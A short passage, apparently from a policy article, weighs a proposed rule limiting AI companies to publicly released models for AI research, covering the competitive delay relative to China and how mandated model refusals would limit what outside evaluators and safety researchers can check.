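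Brinton thinks that limiting companies to publicly released models would still let the United States keep its lead over China. That depends on how long the release takes and how much Chinese companies learn from it. In the Mythos example, Patel's rule would have delayed the model's use in research by about six and a half months. Anthropic could have kept using older models, so it wouldn't have lost the whole period, but a competitor outside American law wouldn't have had to wait. Patel wants the rule to apply to the entire industry, but an American law couldn't ensure this. That is one reason Lifland thinks a longer slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

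Refusals would also limit what the public could check. Users would be unable to test or use the model's ability to do AI research, which may give a company its greatest advantage. Ninety days of refusals would show even less about how the model behaves when it builds a successor. Outside evaluators would need access to a version that doesn't refuse, and so would independent safety researchers if their work counted as frontier AI research.
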